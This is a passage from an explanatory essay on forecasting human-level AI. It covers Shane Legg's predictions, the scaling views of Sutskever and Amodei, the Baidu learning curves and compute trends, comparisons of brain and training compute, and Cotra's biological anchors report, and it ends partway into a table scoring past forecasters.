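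The threshold of a human lifetime also matters less to the forecast than it seems to. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day for eighty years takes in fewer than a billion, and Google's 2007 translation system already used n-gram counts from two trillion. Measured in words, data passed the threshold long before the 2020s, but n-gram counts did not produce general ability. The important part was Legg's condition that somebody first had to find a scalable algorithm. His threshold makes more sense if it includes everything a person sees.

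Legg told Patel that there was a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028, and that he saw no "big walls" ahead. He expected AGI to require new designs as well as larger models. Language models learn quickly from the text in front of them and slowly from training. He thought they lacked something in between, like human memory for recent events. He also thought that real creativity would require a model to search through possibilities, as DeepMind's Go program had done, instead of imitating its data.

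### Minimal AGI

In Google DeepMind's December 2025 podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, Legg again gave a 50 per cent chance by 2028, this time for "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. He expected "full AGI", which would match the whole range of human thought, including the work of great scientists and composers, three to six years later. He had not defined "roughly human level AGI" in 2009, so it is unclear whether minimal AGI is the same target or an easier one.

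Hannah Fry, who interviewed him, remarked on how consistent he had been, and Legg pointed to his 2009 blog. The blog gives 2028 as his mean, however, and his 2011 curve puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 at about 64 per cent. It also puts 43 per cent of the probability before the end of 2025. Since he did not think AGI had arrived by then, the curve leaves

(64 − 43) / (100 − 43) ≈ 37 per cent

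for the three years that remained. The same calculation for October 2023 gives about 50 per cent, as he told Patel. By keeping the number at 50 two years later, Legg had in effect become more optimistic than his old forecast. He had seen two more years of progress, which is a fair reason to be, but a forecaster who repeats the same odds as the deadline approaches has changed his mind.

Legg still argued from hardware about what might come after AGI. The brain uses about 20 watts, while a data centre can use 200 million. Signals in the brain travel at about 30 metres a second, compared with the speed of light, and its channels carry a few hundred pulses a second, compared with about ten billion in a machine. Legg concluded that human intelligence is "absolutely not" the upper limit. The comparison makes it hard to believe that the brain is the best possible thinking machine, although power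 consumption is a poor measure of how well a machine thinks.

Legg proposed a two-stage test for minimal AGI. The system would first have to match typical human performance on every task in a large set, perhaps thousands. A team with permission to examine its inner workings would then spend a month or two looking for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the system cannot. If they found one, the system would fail. In December 2025 he thought existing systems would fail because they learned new skills poorly over long periods and made mistakes in reasoning about pictures, such as misjudging which of two cars is larger when one is further away. He guessed that minimal AGI was about two years away, and said it could be one year or five.

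## Deep learning researchers who bet on scale, 2012–2018

In 2009, Legg thought that computers were probably fast enough and that researchers still had to find the algorithms. After AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012, a few deep learning researchers came to believe they already had the algorithm and that most of the remaining progress would come from scaling it up. People usually credit two of them with seeing this before OpenAI released GPT-2 in February 2019: Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Sutskever said so publicly at the time, but the evidence for Amodei is mostly his later statements.

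### Sutskever's guarantee

In December 2014 Sutskever, then at Google, gave a conference talk on translating with neural networks. He concluded that training a very big neural network on a large dataset guarantees success.

Ilya Sutskever's talk was based on *Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2014), which he wrote with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. One LSTM converted an English sentence into 8,000 numbers, and another turned those numbers into French. Five such systems combined, each with 384 million parameters, scored 34.81 on the BLEU scale, compared with 33.30 for a conventional statistical translator. The networks could produce only 80,000 French words, which lowered their score whenever the human translation contained any other word. The result was impressive for a method with no built-in knowledge of either language, but a gain of 1.5 points on one pair of languages is weak evidence for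 his claim that success was guaranteed.

Sutskever also gave an argument based on the speed of neurons in an O'Reilly interview, *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, probably from around the end of 2015. Neurons fire so slowly, he reasoned, that a signal can pass through only about ten of them in a row in a tenth of a second. If people can solve a problem in a fraction of a second, then a small number of massively parallel steps must be enough to solve it, and a large network with 10 or 15 layers should be able to solve it too. He said that this belief had motivated his work on AlexNet and that the argument went back to the early 1980s.

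The argument makes it plausible that a suitable network exists, but leaves open how big the network must be, how many examples it needs, and whether backpropagation will find the right weights. Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions* reports that Sutskever and a fellow speaker named Jeff, presumably Jeff Dean, admitted that the excitement about deep learning rested on experimental results. The argument also covers only things people can do in a tenth of a second, such as recognising a face or a spoken word, and not slower tasks such as proving a theorem.

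Some of Sutskever's emails from 2017 became public through a lawsuit that Elon Musk, who founded OpenAI with him and others, later brought against the company. In June, Sutskever wrote that 95 per cent of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly, and that running many small ones was much less useful. In July, he wrote that neural networks had been right all along and had only lacked modern hardware, and that no amount of cleverness would produce AGI if computers were too slow. This is a strong claim, but it makes fast computers necessary for AGI, not sufficient. He was also making the case for a bigger computing budget to one of OpenAI's main funders.

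### Bigger models of text

Two experiments with text gave believers in scale better evidence than translation had. In 2016 Rafal Jozefowicz and colleagues at Google trained LSTMs of different sizes to predict the next word in a collection of about a billion words. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. A small network had a perplexity of about 54, and their best single network, with around a billion parameters, had 30. The loss used in scaling laws is the logarithm of perplexity, so it fell by only about 15 per cent, and anyone who looked only at the loss could easily have missed how much better the large model was.

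In April 2017 Alec Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, all then at OpenAI, reported on a network they had trained for a month solely to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. When they used its internal numbers to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, they slightly beat the best published result, with far fewer labelled examples than other methods needed. One unit tracked the reviewer's opinion almost by itself, although the training data had no labels for opinion. OpenAI suggested that this was a general property of certain large networks that learn to predict what comes next.

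The sentiment neuron supports Sutskever's hunch that prediction can produce understanding, at least in a limited sense. But sentiment was an easy case, because whether the writer liked the product is probably the most useful single fact for predicting the words of a review.

### Three hundred million photographs

Since 2012, image-recognition networks had grown larger and GPUs more powerful, but the standard training set had stayed at about a million pictures. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017), Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues tested the effect of using 300 million roughly labelled pictures. They trained a network to label these pictures, then used it as the starting point for other tasks, such as finding and outlining objects in a photograph.

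On a standard object-detection test scored out of 100, a network first trained on ImageNet scored 34.3, one first trained on the 300 million pictures scored 36.7, and one first trained on both scored 37.4. Sun and colleagues also trained on subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million pictures, and the score rose with the logarithm of the number of pictures.

Further experiments helped to explain the gain:

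- A network with 152 layers gained 3 points from the extra data, and one with 50 layers gained 1.9, so the network had to be big enough to use the pictures.
- With 30 million pictures in each case, 18,000 categories of label worked hardly better than about 1,000, so the gain came from the pictures and not from finer labels.
- The score was still rising when training stopped after four passes through the data. The planned ten passes would have taken about five months on their 50 GPUs.

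Sun and colleagues thought their figures underestimated the value of data, but they described the gains as modest improvements in return for exponential increases in data. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) notes that a 2018 study by Mahajan and colleagues found the same logarithmic pattern with Instagram pictures.

### Baidu's learning curves

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, made the most careful measurements of the period. Their team at Baidu used about 50 years of GPU time. For each of four tasks they took a large training set and cut it into pieces, each about twice as large as the one before. They then searched for the network size that did best on each piece and recorded its error on new examples. The errors followed a power law,

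ε(m) = α × m^β,

where ε is the error, m is the amount of training data, α is a constant for the task and β is a negative exponent. A β further from zero means faster improvement. Suppose that an image classifier gets 40 per cent of new pictures wrong after training on 100,000. Hestness and colleagues measured β = −0.309 for images, so after training on a million the classifier should get

40 × 10^(−0.309) ≈ 20 per cent

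wrong. The table applies the same calculation to their other exponents. The tasks use different measures of error, so it shows how steep each curve is and not which task is harder.

| Task | β | Fall in error with ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | −0.309 | 51% | 9 times |
| Speech | −0.299 | 50% | 10 times |
| Translation | −0.128 | 26% | 225 times |
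| Text, by character | −0.094 | 19% | 1,600 times |
| Text, by word | −0.066 | 14% | 36,000 times |

The computing needed for training grows faster than the data, because the best network also gets larger. For word prediction, the number of parameters grew roughly as the 0.69 power of the amount of text, so ten times the text needed about five times the parameters. If the network reads the text the same number of times, training takes about 49 times as much computing. Halving the loss would take about 50 million times as much computing.

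Text therefore had the flattest curve of the tasks they measured, yet researchers later built their most general systems by training on it. Text is the cheapest data to collect because it needs no labels, and Jozefowicz's results had shown that a small fall in the loss can mean a much better model. Still, a reader in 2017 could reasonably have concluded from the curves that text was the least promising place to spend money on scale.

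Hestness and colleagues found it curious that Sun's group had reported a logarithm instead of a power law. The two are hard to tell apart over a short range. Writing b for −β,

m^(−b) = e^(−b × ln m) ≈ 1 − b × ln m

when b × ln m is small, so a shallow power law looks like a straight line against the logarithm of the data. Over a long enough range the logarithm has to fail, because accuracy cannot pass 100 per cent. Other groups had also seen power laws between 2015 and 2018, according to *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019). Later studies of much larger networks found them again in both language and vision, as *A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets* (2023) recounts.

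One of Baidu's conclusions has held up badly. Changing the network's design moved the curve up or down but left β almost the same, so Hestness and colleagues suggested that researchers could compare new designs on small datasets. They had tested several kinds of network, but not the transformer, which had been introduced six months earlier and whose main advantage appeared only at scale.

The paper forecast that each faster generation of hardware would bring a predictable improvement in accuracy, until accuracy reached a limit set by factors such as wrong labels and ambiguous examples. It did not predict general intelligence.

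### Amodei's big blob of compute

Amodei had worked at Baidu too. In 2023 he told Patel, in *The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, that he formed his view of scale gradually between 2014 and 2017. His first job in AI, in Andrew Ng's group, was to build the best speech recogniser he could with plenty of data and GPUs. He tried the simplest changes, such as adding layers, training longer and adding recordings, and saw the same steady gains each time. He assumed this was specific to speech until he met Sutskever, who told him that the models "just want to learn". He then saw the same pattern at OpenAI in robotics and the video game Dota.

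A paper of the time backs up the part about speech. Amodei and his Baidu colleagues published a recogniser called Deep Speech 2, and Hestness and colleagues point out that its error fell as a power law when the training data grew. For the later step, from speech to intelligence in general, the evidence is weaker. Amodei wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which outsiders know mainly through his interviews. In early 2026 he described it to Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*. It argued that clever new techniques matter very little, and that only a few things matter much. He thought he had listed seven:

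- the amount of raw compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality of the data, which must cover a broad range
- how long the training lasts
- an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting the next word or earning a reward
- two items about keeping the numbers inside the network stable

Several of these items are methods rather than resources. The ones on numerical stability cover problems like the badly chosen initial weights that Hinton blamed for the failures of the 1980s, and someone had to come up with the objective of predicting text. The hypothesis is therefore broader than the claim that computing power is enough. It is also harder to refute, because if a large network disappoints, a believer can always say that the data were too narrow or the objective was wrong.

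The date is uncertain as well. Amodei placed the document in 2017, but said that OpenAI's first GPT model had just come out when he wrote it, and that model appeared in June 2018. He also said that Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, from March 2019, came a couple of years later, which fits 2017 better. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, he said that he and his future co-founders were among the first to recognise the scaling hypothesis in 2019 and 2020. These accounts are compatible if he had a hunch first and measured it later. One commentary on the interview, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, accepts that he has not rewritten his past views, but this is only one reader's judgement. All of these dates except the last would mean that he held the hypothesis before GPT-2.

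### Computing that doubled every 3.4 months

The best dated evidence of Amodei's view is *AI and compute* (2018), an OpenAI post he wrote with Danny Hernandez. It estimated the training compute of well-known systems from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. The compute used in the largest runs had grown more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. If it had doubled every two years, the pace of Moore's law, it would have grown only sevenfold. The post originally gave doubling times of 3.5 months for compute and 18 months for Moore's law, according to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*.

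Better chips caused part of this growth, but most came from researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. OpenAI later extended the estimates back to 1959 and found that training compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law. The price trends that Moravec and Kurzweil extrapolated were therefore a fair guide to how much computing AI researchers used until 2012, but usage grew much faster than those trends afterward.

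Amodei and Hernandez wrote that more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance in many areas of AI at the time, but that it sometimes only exposed the weaknesses of existing algorithms. They also listed important results that had used little compute. Training the transformer took about 8×10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly as much as Sutskever's translation network and 1/20,000 as much as AlphaGo Zero.

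Amodei and Hernandez thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term, but it stopped almost at once. *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening* found that the largest runs grew by less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten. Later estimates that cover more systems give a doubling time of 5.7 months between 2012 and 2022, or growth of about 4.3 times a year, which is within the range that Sarma and colleagues report. Amodei and Hernandez were right that training compute would grow much faster than Moore's law, but they overestimated the rate.

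### Why others expected diminishing returns

Most researchers did not share Sutskever's confidence. Sun and colleagues asked several of their peers what much larger datasets would do, and the general view was that performance would improve by less and less. The peers had some evidence, because object-detection scores had leveled off in an earlier study of 100 million pictures from the photo site Flickr. Sun's group attributed this mainly to that study's small networks, and also to its noisier labels and less varied pictures. In their own experiment scores did not level off, but the peers were right that the gains would shrink, as the first 10 million pictures raised scores by much more per picture than the last 200 million.

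In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Ryan Carey (2018) argued that experiments growing as fast as OpenAI had reported would soon become too expensive. A rough calculation supports this. OpenAI thought that the hardware for the largest runs cost several million dollars. If compute grows tenfold each year while a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, spending has to grow about sevenfold a year. Starting from $5 million, it reaches nearly $600 billion in six years, over half of OpenAI's trillion-dollar figure for the world's yearly spending on hardware.

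Other critics thought the method itself was limited. François Chollet, a Google engineer who wrote a widely used deep learning library, argued in 2017 that more layers and more data would only superficially relieve the method's problems. He wrote that a deep network learns a smooth mapping from inputs to outputs, and that most programs, even one that sorts a list, are very hard to express that way. In January 2018 the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that deep learning needs too many examples, transfers poorly to new situations and would have to be combined with other techniques to reach AGI. Even Hinton told the news site Axios in September 2017 that he was deeply suspicious of backpropagation and that the field might have to start again.

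Chollet and Marcus described real weaknesses of the networks of 2017. They did not anticipate that a large enough language model would learn to write a sorting program or work through a problem in written steps, and so get around the limits of a single pass through its layers. Researchers could not settle the matter from the measured curves. Amodei said in 2023 that the loss was sometimes predictable to several significant figures, but that nobody could predict when a model would learn arithmetic or programming.

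### What Sutskever and Amodei say now

Sutskever has changed his emphasis most. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that the field was now returning to research, "just with big computers". He did not think a hundred times more scale would transform everything. His 2014 guarantee had required a large dataset, and he now pointed out that training text is finite. He also said AlexNet had needed two GPUs and the transformer no more than 64. In 2017 he had told Musk that nearly all progress came from big experiments, but by 2025 he thought a company could prove a new idea without the largest computers.

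He expected current methods to go some distance and then "peter out". According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements and not stall, but that something important would still be missing. He said this was generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new cases, and he thought models were dramatically worse at it than people.

Amodei says he still holds the hypothesis he held in 2017 and has become more confident in it. He recalled giving it about even odds in 2019. In 2026 he put a 90 per cent chance on having, within ten years, what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. He has extended the hypothesis from predicting text to reinforcement learning, where he said that scores on mathematics contests and many other tasks rise with the logarithm of training time. Sun and colleagues had found the same kind of curve for pictures.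 He admits he was wrong in 2020, when he thought that GPT-3 had already learned most of language and that adding reinforcement learning might be more efficient than building a larger model, because larger models kept improving.

Amodei and Sutskever draw different conclusions from the fact that a language model trains on trillions of words while a person learns from a tiny fraction of that. Amodei thinks the gap may not matter. People inherit a great deal from evolution, whereas a network starts from random weights, so he places its training somewhere between evolution and a lifetime's learning. Sutskever grants that evolution may explain sight and movement, but argues that mathematics and programming are too recent for it to explain why people learn them from few examples. He infers that the brain uses a better learning principle, which researchers have yet to reproduce. He also allows that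 neurons may do more computing than people think.

Sutskever's argument better explains how people learn mathematics, but it does not show that a network cannot reach the same ability with far more data. Amodei's position requires only that a network can do so. Both men also have a commercial interest in their answers. Anthropic sells the products of very large training runs, while Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion, much less than its largest rivals, and depends on finding a better idea.

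Sutskever and Amodei agree more on dates than on methods. Sutskever expects that between 2030 and 2045 there will be a system that learns as well as a person, and Amodei thinks it would be "crazy" to say that his country of geniuses won't exist by 2035.

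## Computing power to run a brain and computing power to train one

Amodei and Sutskever compared people with language models by the number of words each learns from. They could also have compared operations, but the result would depend on whether they counted those used to run a system or to train it. Running compute, in FLOP/s, is the speed a finished system needs, and training compute, in FLOP, is the total used to produce the system by learning. Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom all estimated running compute and based their forecast dates on it.

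Training a network can take far more computing power than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of the 152-layer network that won the ImageNet contest in 2015. It needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture, and training it took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times as much. Training takes so much because the computer has to run the network over and over.

This was easy to overlook, and J. Storrs Hall did so in an article for the Foresight Institute around 2009. In his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, he had expected a $1,000 machine with Moravec's level of computing power in about 2020. Two years later, graphics cards offered a couple of trillion FLOP/s for about $500, and he wrote that a hobbyist could now build such a machine. He set Moravec's level at about 3×10¹³ operations a second, halfway between Moravec's two estimates on a logarithmic scale.

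GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Running it at human reading speed, about three tokens a second, takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, or 10¹² FLOP/s. Hall's machine could have run about thirty copies if it had enough memory. Training GPT-3 on its 300 billion tokens used about 3×10²³ FLOP, which would have taken the same machine 300 years.

### Lifetimes of computing

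A brain also learns, so one can estimate the computing that goes into a person's education. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds. With Moravec's 1998 estimate, a brain performs

10¹⁴ × 10⁹ = 10²³ operations

in that time, and with Kurzweil's 2005 figure of 10¹⁶ it performs 10²⁵. OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4, its 2023 model, but outside estimates put it at about 2×10²⁵ FLOP. That is 200 lifetimes by Moravec's figure and two by Kurzweil's.

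The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. It used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Some newer models may have used more without their developers saying so. The table shows the training computation of both models in human lifetimes of brain computation, using brain estimates that span Carlsmith's range.

| Brain estimate, FLOP/s | One lifetime, FLOP | GPT-4, in lifetimes | Grok 4, in lifetimes |
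|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec, 1998) | 10²³ | 200 | 5,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 20 | 500 |
| 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil, 2005) | 10²⁵ | 2 | 50 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 0.2 | 5 |

The training figures are uncertain too, though much less so than the brain figures. Epoch AI estimated that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 1.1×10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, based on a remark by its developer, Anthropic, that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Epoch AI labels its figures for several other models "speculative".

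Carlsmith's range comes mainly from counting signals. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes on 0.1 to 2 signals a second, for a total of roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. Allowing one to a hundred operations per signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He also considered a physical limit. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3×10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most about 7×10²¹ bits a second. Carlsmith put the probability that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s below 10 per cent. If it did take that much, Grok 4's training would have used one two-thousandth of the computation a brain does in a lifetime.

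Conclusions about today's learning methods depend on which brain estimate is used. If Moravec was right, developers have used thousands of human lifetimes' worth of computing on a single system that still lacks some ordinary human abilities, so their methods must be far less efficient than a child's learning. If the figure is 10¹⁷, the largest known run amounts to only five lifetimes, and a shortage of computing could still explain much of the gap. Sutskever has suggested that neurons may do more computing than people think, which, if true, would weaken his own case that the brain has a better learning principle.

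Moravec's figure also implies that a lifetime of learning is now cheap. At the end of 2025, a dollar's worth of AI chips could perform about 9×10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or 8×10¹⁷ FLOP in a hundred days at full speed. A lifetime of learning that takes 10²³ FLOP would need about $130,000 of chips for a hundred days, and one that takes 10²⁵ FLOP would need about $13 million. Many university laboratories could afford the smaller sum, but none has produced a machine that learns as well as a person. Either Moravec's brain estimate is much too low or something other than computing is missing, such as a better learning method or whatever evolution supplies before birth.

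A lifetime of brain computing is also different from a lifetime of experience. Ajeya Cotra estimated that a person would need about 10¹¹ seconds, or a hundred lifetimes, to read GPT-3's 300 billion tokens. But the model's training compute equaled only three lifetimes of brain computing by Moravec's figure and a thirtieth of one by Kurzweil's. A network of that size does little computing on each word and compensates by training on an enormous number of words.

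Systems trained with more compute are not always more capable, either. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model but did not seem markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. The article also points out that companies spend heavily on experiments before a large run to find out which training methods work. The lifetime figures leave out both those experiments and the evolution of the brain.

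### Forecasters who came close

In 1950, Turing distinguished the child machine from its education, but did not estimate how much computing the education would take. A machine that learned as a child does would need to run only as fast as a brain, but for many years. Running compute was therefore reasonable to estimate for anyone who had this kind of learning in mind. But if someone had built Moravec's $1,000 machine in 2025 and taught it at a human pace, it would not reach age thirty until 2055. To complete the same thirty years of learning in three months, the builder would need 120 such machines.

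Moravec came closer in 1998, when he wrote that factory computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own would process its training examples. For a human-level robot, that means 10¹⁷ operations a second. In a year such a computer would perform 3×10²⁴ operations, which is as many as a human brain performs in thirty lifetimes, by his figure, and about a seventh of the number used to train GPT-4. This total was a good guess for its time, but he didn't calculate it, and he based his forecast dates on the robot's computer, not the factory's.

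Moravec and Legg both expected researchers to use faster computers to search for algorithms, but neither estimated how much computing power the search would take. Legg's comparison of training data with a person's lifetime experience comes closer to a training estimate, but it dates from 2023.

### Cotra's biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) based its forecast on training compute. Cotra asked how much computing it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with the algorithms of 2020, and when somebody could afford it. She defined TAI as AI that would raise the world's economic growth from about 3 per cent a year to about 30. She worked with Carlsmith at the foundation Open Philanthropy, and both of their reports grew partly out of discussions with Amodei, one of the foundation's technical advisers.

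Her main estimate used the formula

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the computing the system does for each "subjective second", the amount of experience a person has in one second. P is its number of parameters, and it needs K × P^α training examples, with α around 0.8. H is the "horizon length", the number of subjective seconds in one example.

Cotra calculated F by multiplying Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by ten, because she thought the designs of 2020 were less efficient than the brain. She estimated from existing networks that there would be about one parameter for every thirty operations a second, which made P 3×10¹⁴, close to the number of synapses in a brain.

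Cotra was most uncertain about H, the time a system must wait for feedback on its work. A system learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one learning to run a business may wait months. Cotra thought plausible values ran from one second to several years, and the computing power needed for training rises in proportion to H. She therefore split this estimate into three, with median horizons of about 32 seconds, nine hours and one year.

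Her other anchors used different biological quantities:

| Anchor | What it is based on | Median training compute, FLOP | Her weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a brain's computing from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | brain-sized network, seconds to minutes per example | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | brain-speed network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3×10³³ | 10% |
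| Neural network, medium horizon | brain-sized network, hours per example | 3×10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | brain-sized network, about a year per example | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | all the computing in animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She gave the remaining 10 per cent to the possibility that even the evolution anchor was too low.

The lifetime anchor begins with the same multiplication as before, 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised it a thousandfold, partly because existing networks needed far more experience than a person, and partly because babies may be born with a head start in recognising faces or learning language. She then reasoned that if 10²³ to 10²⁷ FLOP had been enough, some company would probably have paid for such a run already, since DeepMind had trained its StarCraft program AlphaStar with about 10²³ FLOP for around $1 million. She therefore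 lowered the probability of those values, which moved the median to 10²⁸ FLOP. Her argument was sensible, but it assumes that companies knew what a larger run would produce, and in 2020 few did.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra took about 10¹⁶ seconds since the first nervous systems and supposed that a typical ancestor was something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose neurons do perhaps 10⁴ FLOP/s. With 10²¹ such animals alive at any moment, evolution used

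10¹⁶ × 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

At 2025 chip prices, a hundred-day run of that size would cost more than a billion times the world's yearly output. The anchor serves as a rough upper limit, because evolution did produce intelligence with that much computing. Cotra thought engineers could do far better. By her figures, AlphaStar used less computing than evolution did in one second, yet it could do much more than the earliest jellyfish. The estimate is not a strict limit, because it leaves out the computing needed to simulate a world for the animals to live in.

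The genome anchor assumes a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, roughly 750 million, a figure Kurzweil had used in his argument against Allen. Running at a brain's speed, such a network would do millions of operations per parameter every second, while existing networks did about 1 to 100 per parameter each time they ran. Cotra doubted that researchers could design one soon.

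To turn these amounts into dates, she forecast the price of computing, the growth of spending and the improvement of algorithms. According to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, she gave transformative AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. Yudkowsky rejected the whole method.

Vanessa Kosoy raised a narrower objection in the discussion of his essay. She asked why anyone should expect a brain-sized network, trained with current algorithms, to perform as well as a brain, and why the computing power needed to train with future algorithms should follow the same curve. Cotra's formula can't settle these questions, because it assumes that a scaling law measured on small networks holds for networks thousands of times larger and for much harder tasks.

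### What became of Cotra's inputs

By 2026, other researchers could compare her assumptions with six years of data. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who checked a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, against Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson had come close on the growth of spending and the price of computing. Neither accounted for training runs getting longer, which by Epoch AI's estimate contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

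Their big mistake was underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra relied mainly on OpenAI's finding that the computing needed to match AlexNet had halved about every 16 months. She lowered that rate to about 30 per cent a year because she thought researchers improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on the broad abilities that transformative AI would need. The actual rate was about 200 per cent a year, or a tripling each year, close to what Ho and colleagues found for language models. AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target, and better methods save more computing on hard targets, as they did with chess programs. Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of her forecast she had studied least.

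Effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, grew about 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold Cotra and Davidson expected. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of nearly 700. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. By 2022, Cotra had moved her median forecast up to 2040.

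The largest known training run, for Grok 4, came five years after her report. If algorithms improved threefold a year, they were about 240 times as efficient by then, so its 5×10²⁶ FLOP corresponds to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is ten times her lifetime median, and the world economy is nowhere near growing by 30 per cent a year. Her decision to give that anchor a weight of only 5 per cent looks right so far.

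The short-horizon median is about 80 times higher and, at 10.7-fold annual growth, would be reached about two years later, in 2027. The medium-horizon median, to which she gave the most weight, would take about five years, until around the end of 2030. These dates assume that spending keeps growing at its recent pace and that the efficiency gains measured on text prediction also apply to much harder tasks. The second assumption is shaky because Gundlach and colleagues found that the gains depend heavily on scale.

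It is less clear which horizon was right. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that seconds were too short, because AI systems can already finish tasks that take people hours and are not yet AGI. But the length of a task and the length of a training example are different things. Developers train language models mostly by having them predict the next token, which gives feedback many times in a subjective second. The models can then do programming work that takes a person hours. This supports a view several researchers had suggested to Cotra, that learning to predict what comes next would account for most of the computation used in training. Developers now also train on longer tasks with reinforcement learning, so the evidence is mixed.

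If training compute sets the date, an error in the brain estimate matters less than it did for Moravec. Crossing Carlsmith's range would take about 23 years through falling chip prices alone, but less than six at the recent growth rate of training compute. Epoch AI finds that training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It lists xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. But Carey's objection about cost still applies, and such growth can't last for decades.

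### How many copies can run

The computing power needed to run a trained system still determines how many copies can work at once. Developers need to train a model only once, and they can then run as many copies as the combined speed of the available chips divided by the speed each copy needs.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 7×10²⁰ FLOP/s in 16-bit numbers. If a human-level system needed Moravec's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the site could run seven million copies. It could run 700,000 at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 70,000 at Kurzweil's 10¹⁶. The old brain estimates therefore still matter a great deal for predicting how human-level AI would affect the economy, even if they no longer determine when forecasters expect it to arrive.

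A large training run also requires enough chips to run many copies of the trained system. Training GPT-3 in one month takes chips that deliver about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and once training ends, those chips can run around 100,000 copies at human reading speed. A system that matched Cotra's short-horizon anchor, with 10³¹ FLOP of training over a year and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for each copy, would leave its developer with enough computing power for about 30 million copies. Shulman and Sandberg had expected many copies if the software came late and unused hardware piled up in the meantime, but large training runs make many copies possible even without that delay.

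In practice these chips can't all run copies, because developers also need them for experiments and the next training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing the largest developers use for research, training and running their models.

Arithmetic speed alone is also a poor guide to how many copies can run, since each copy needs memory and the chips must exchange data quickly. Epoch AI's *Publications* page lists a finding from November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The testing firm Artificial Analysis directly measures how many agents a system can support per megawatt at an acceptable speed. A megawatt would supply 50,000 human brains at 20 watts each.

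Since about 2024, developers have also had models work through hard problems in long written steps before answering. Running a model this way takes more computing power and often gives better answers. The owner of a data centre can therefore use the same chips to run more copies of a model or to let each copy work longer on a problem.

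## Were the compute forecasters right or lucky?

Most of the forecasters were only partly right. The table separates their forecasts into the hardware trend, the compute needed for human-level AI, the route to working systems and the date. "Open" marks a date that has not yet passed.

| Forecaster | Hardware trend | Compute needed | Route | Date for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962–1965 | No price trend | A network on the scale of the cortex; untested | Right in outline: a trained network | 1978, wrong |
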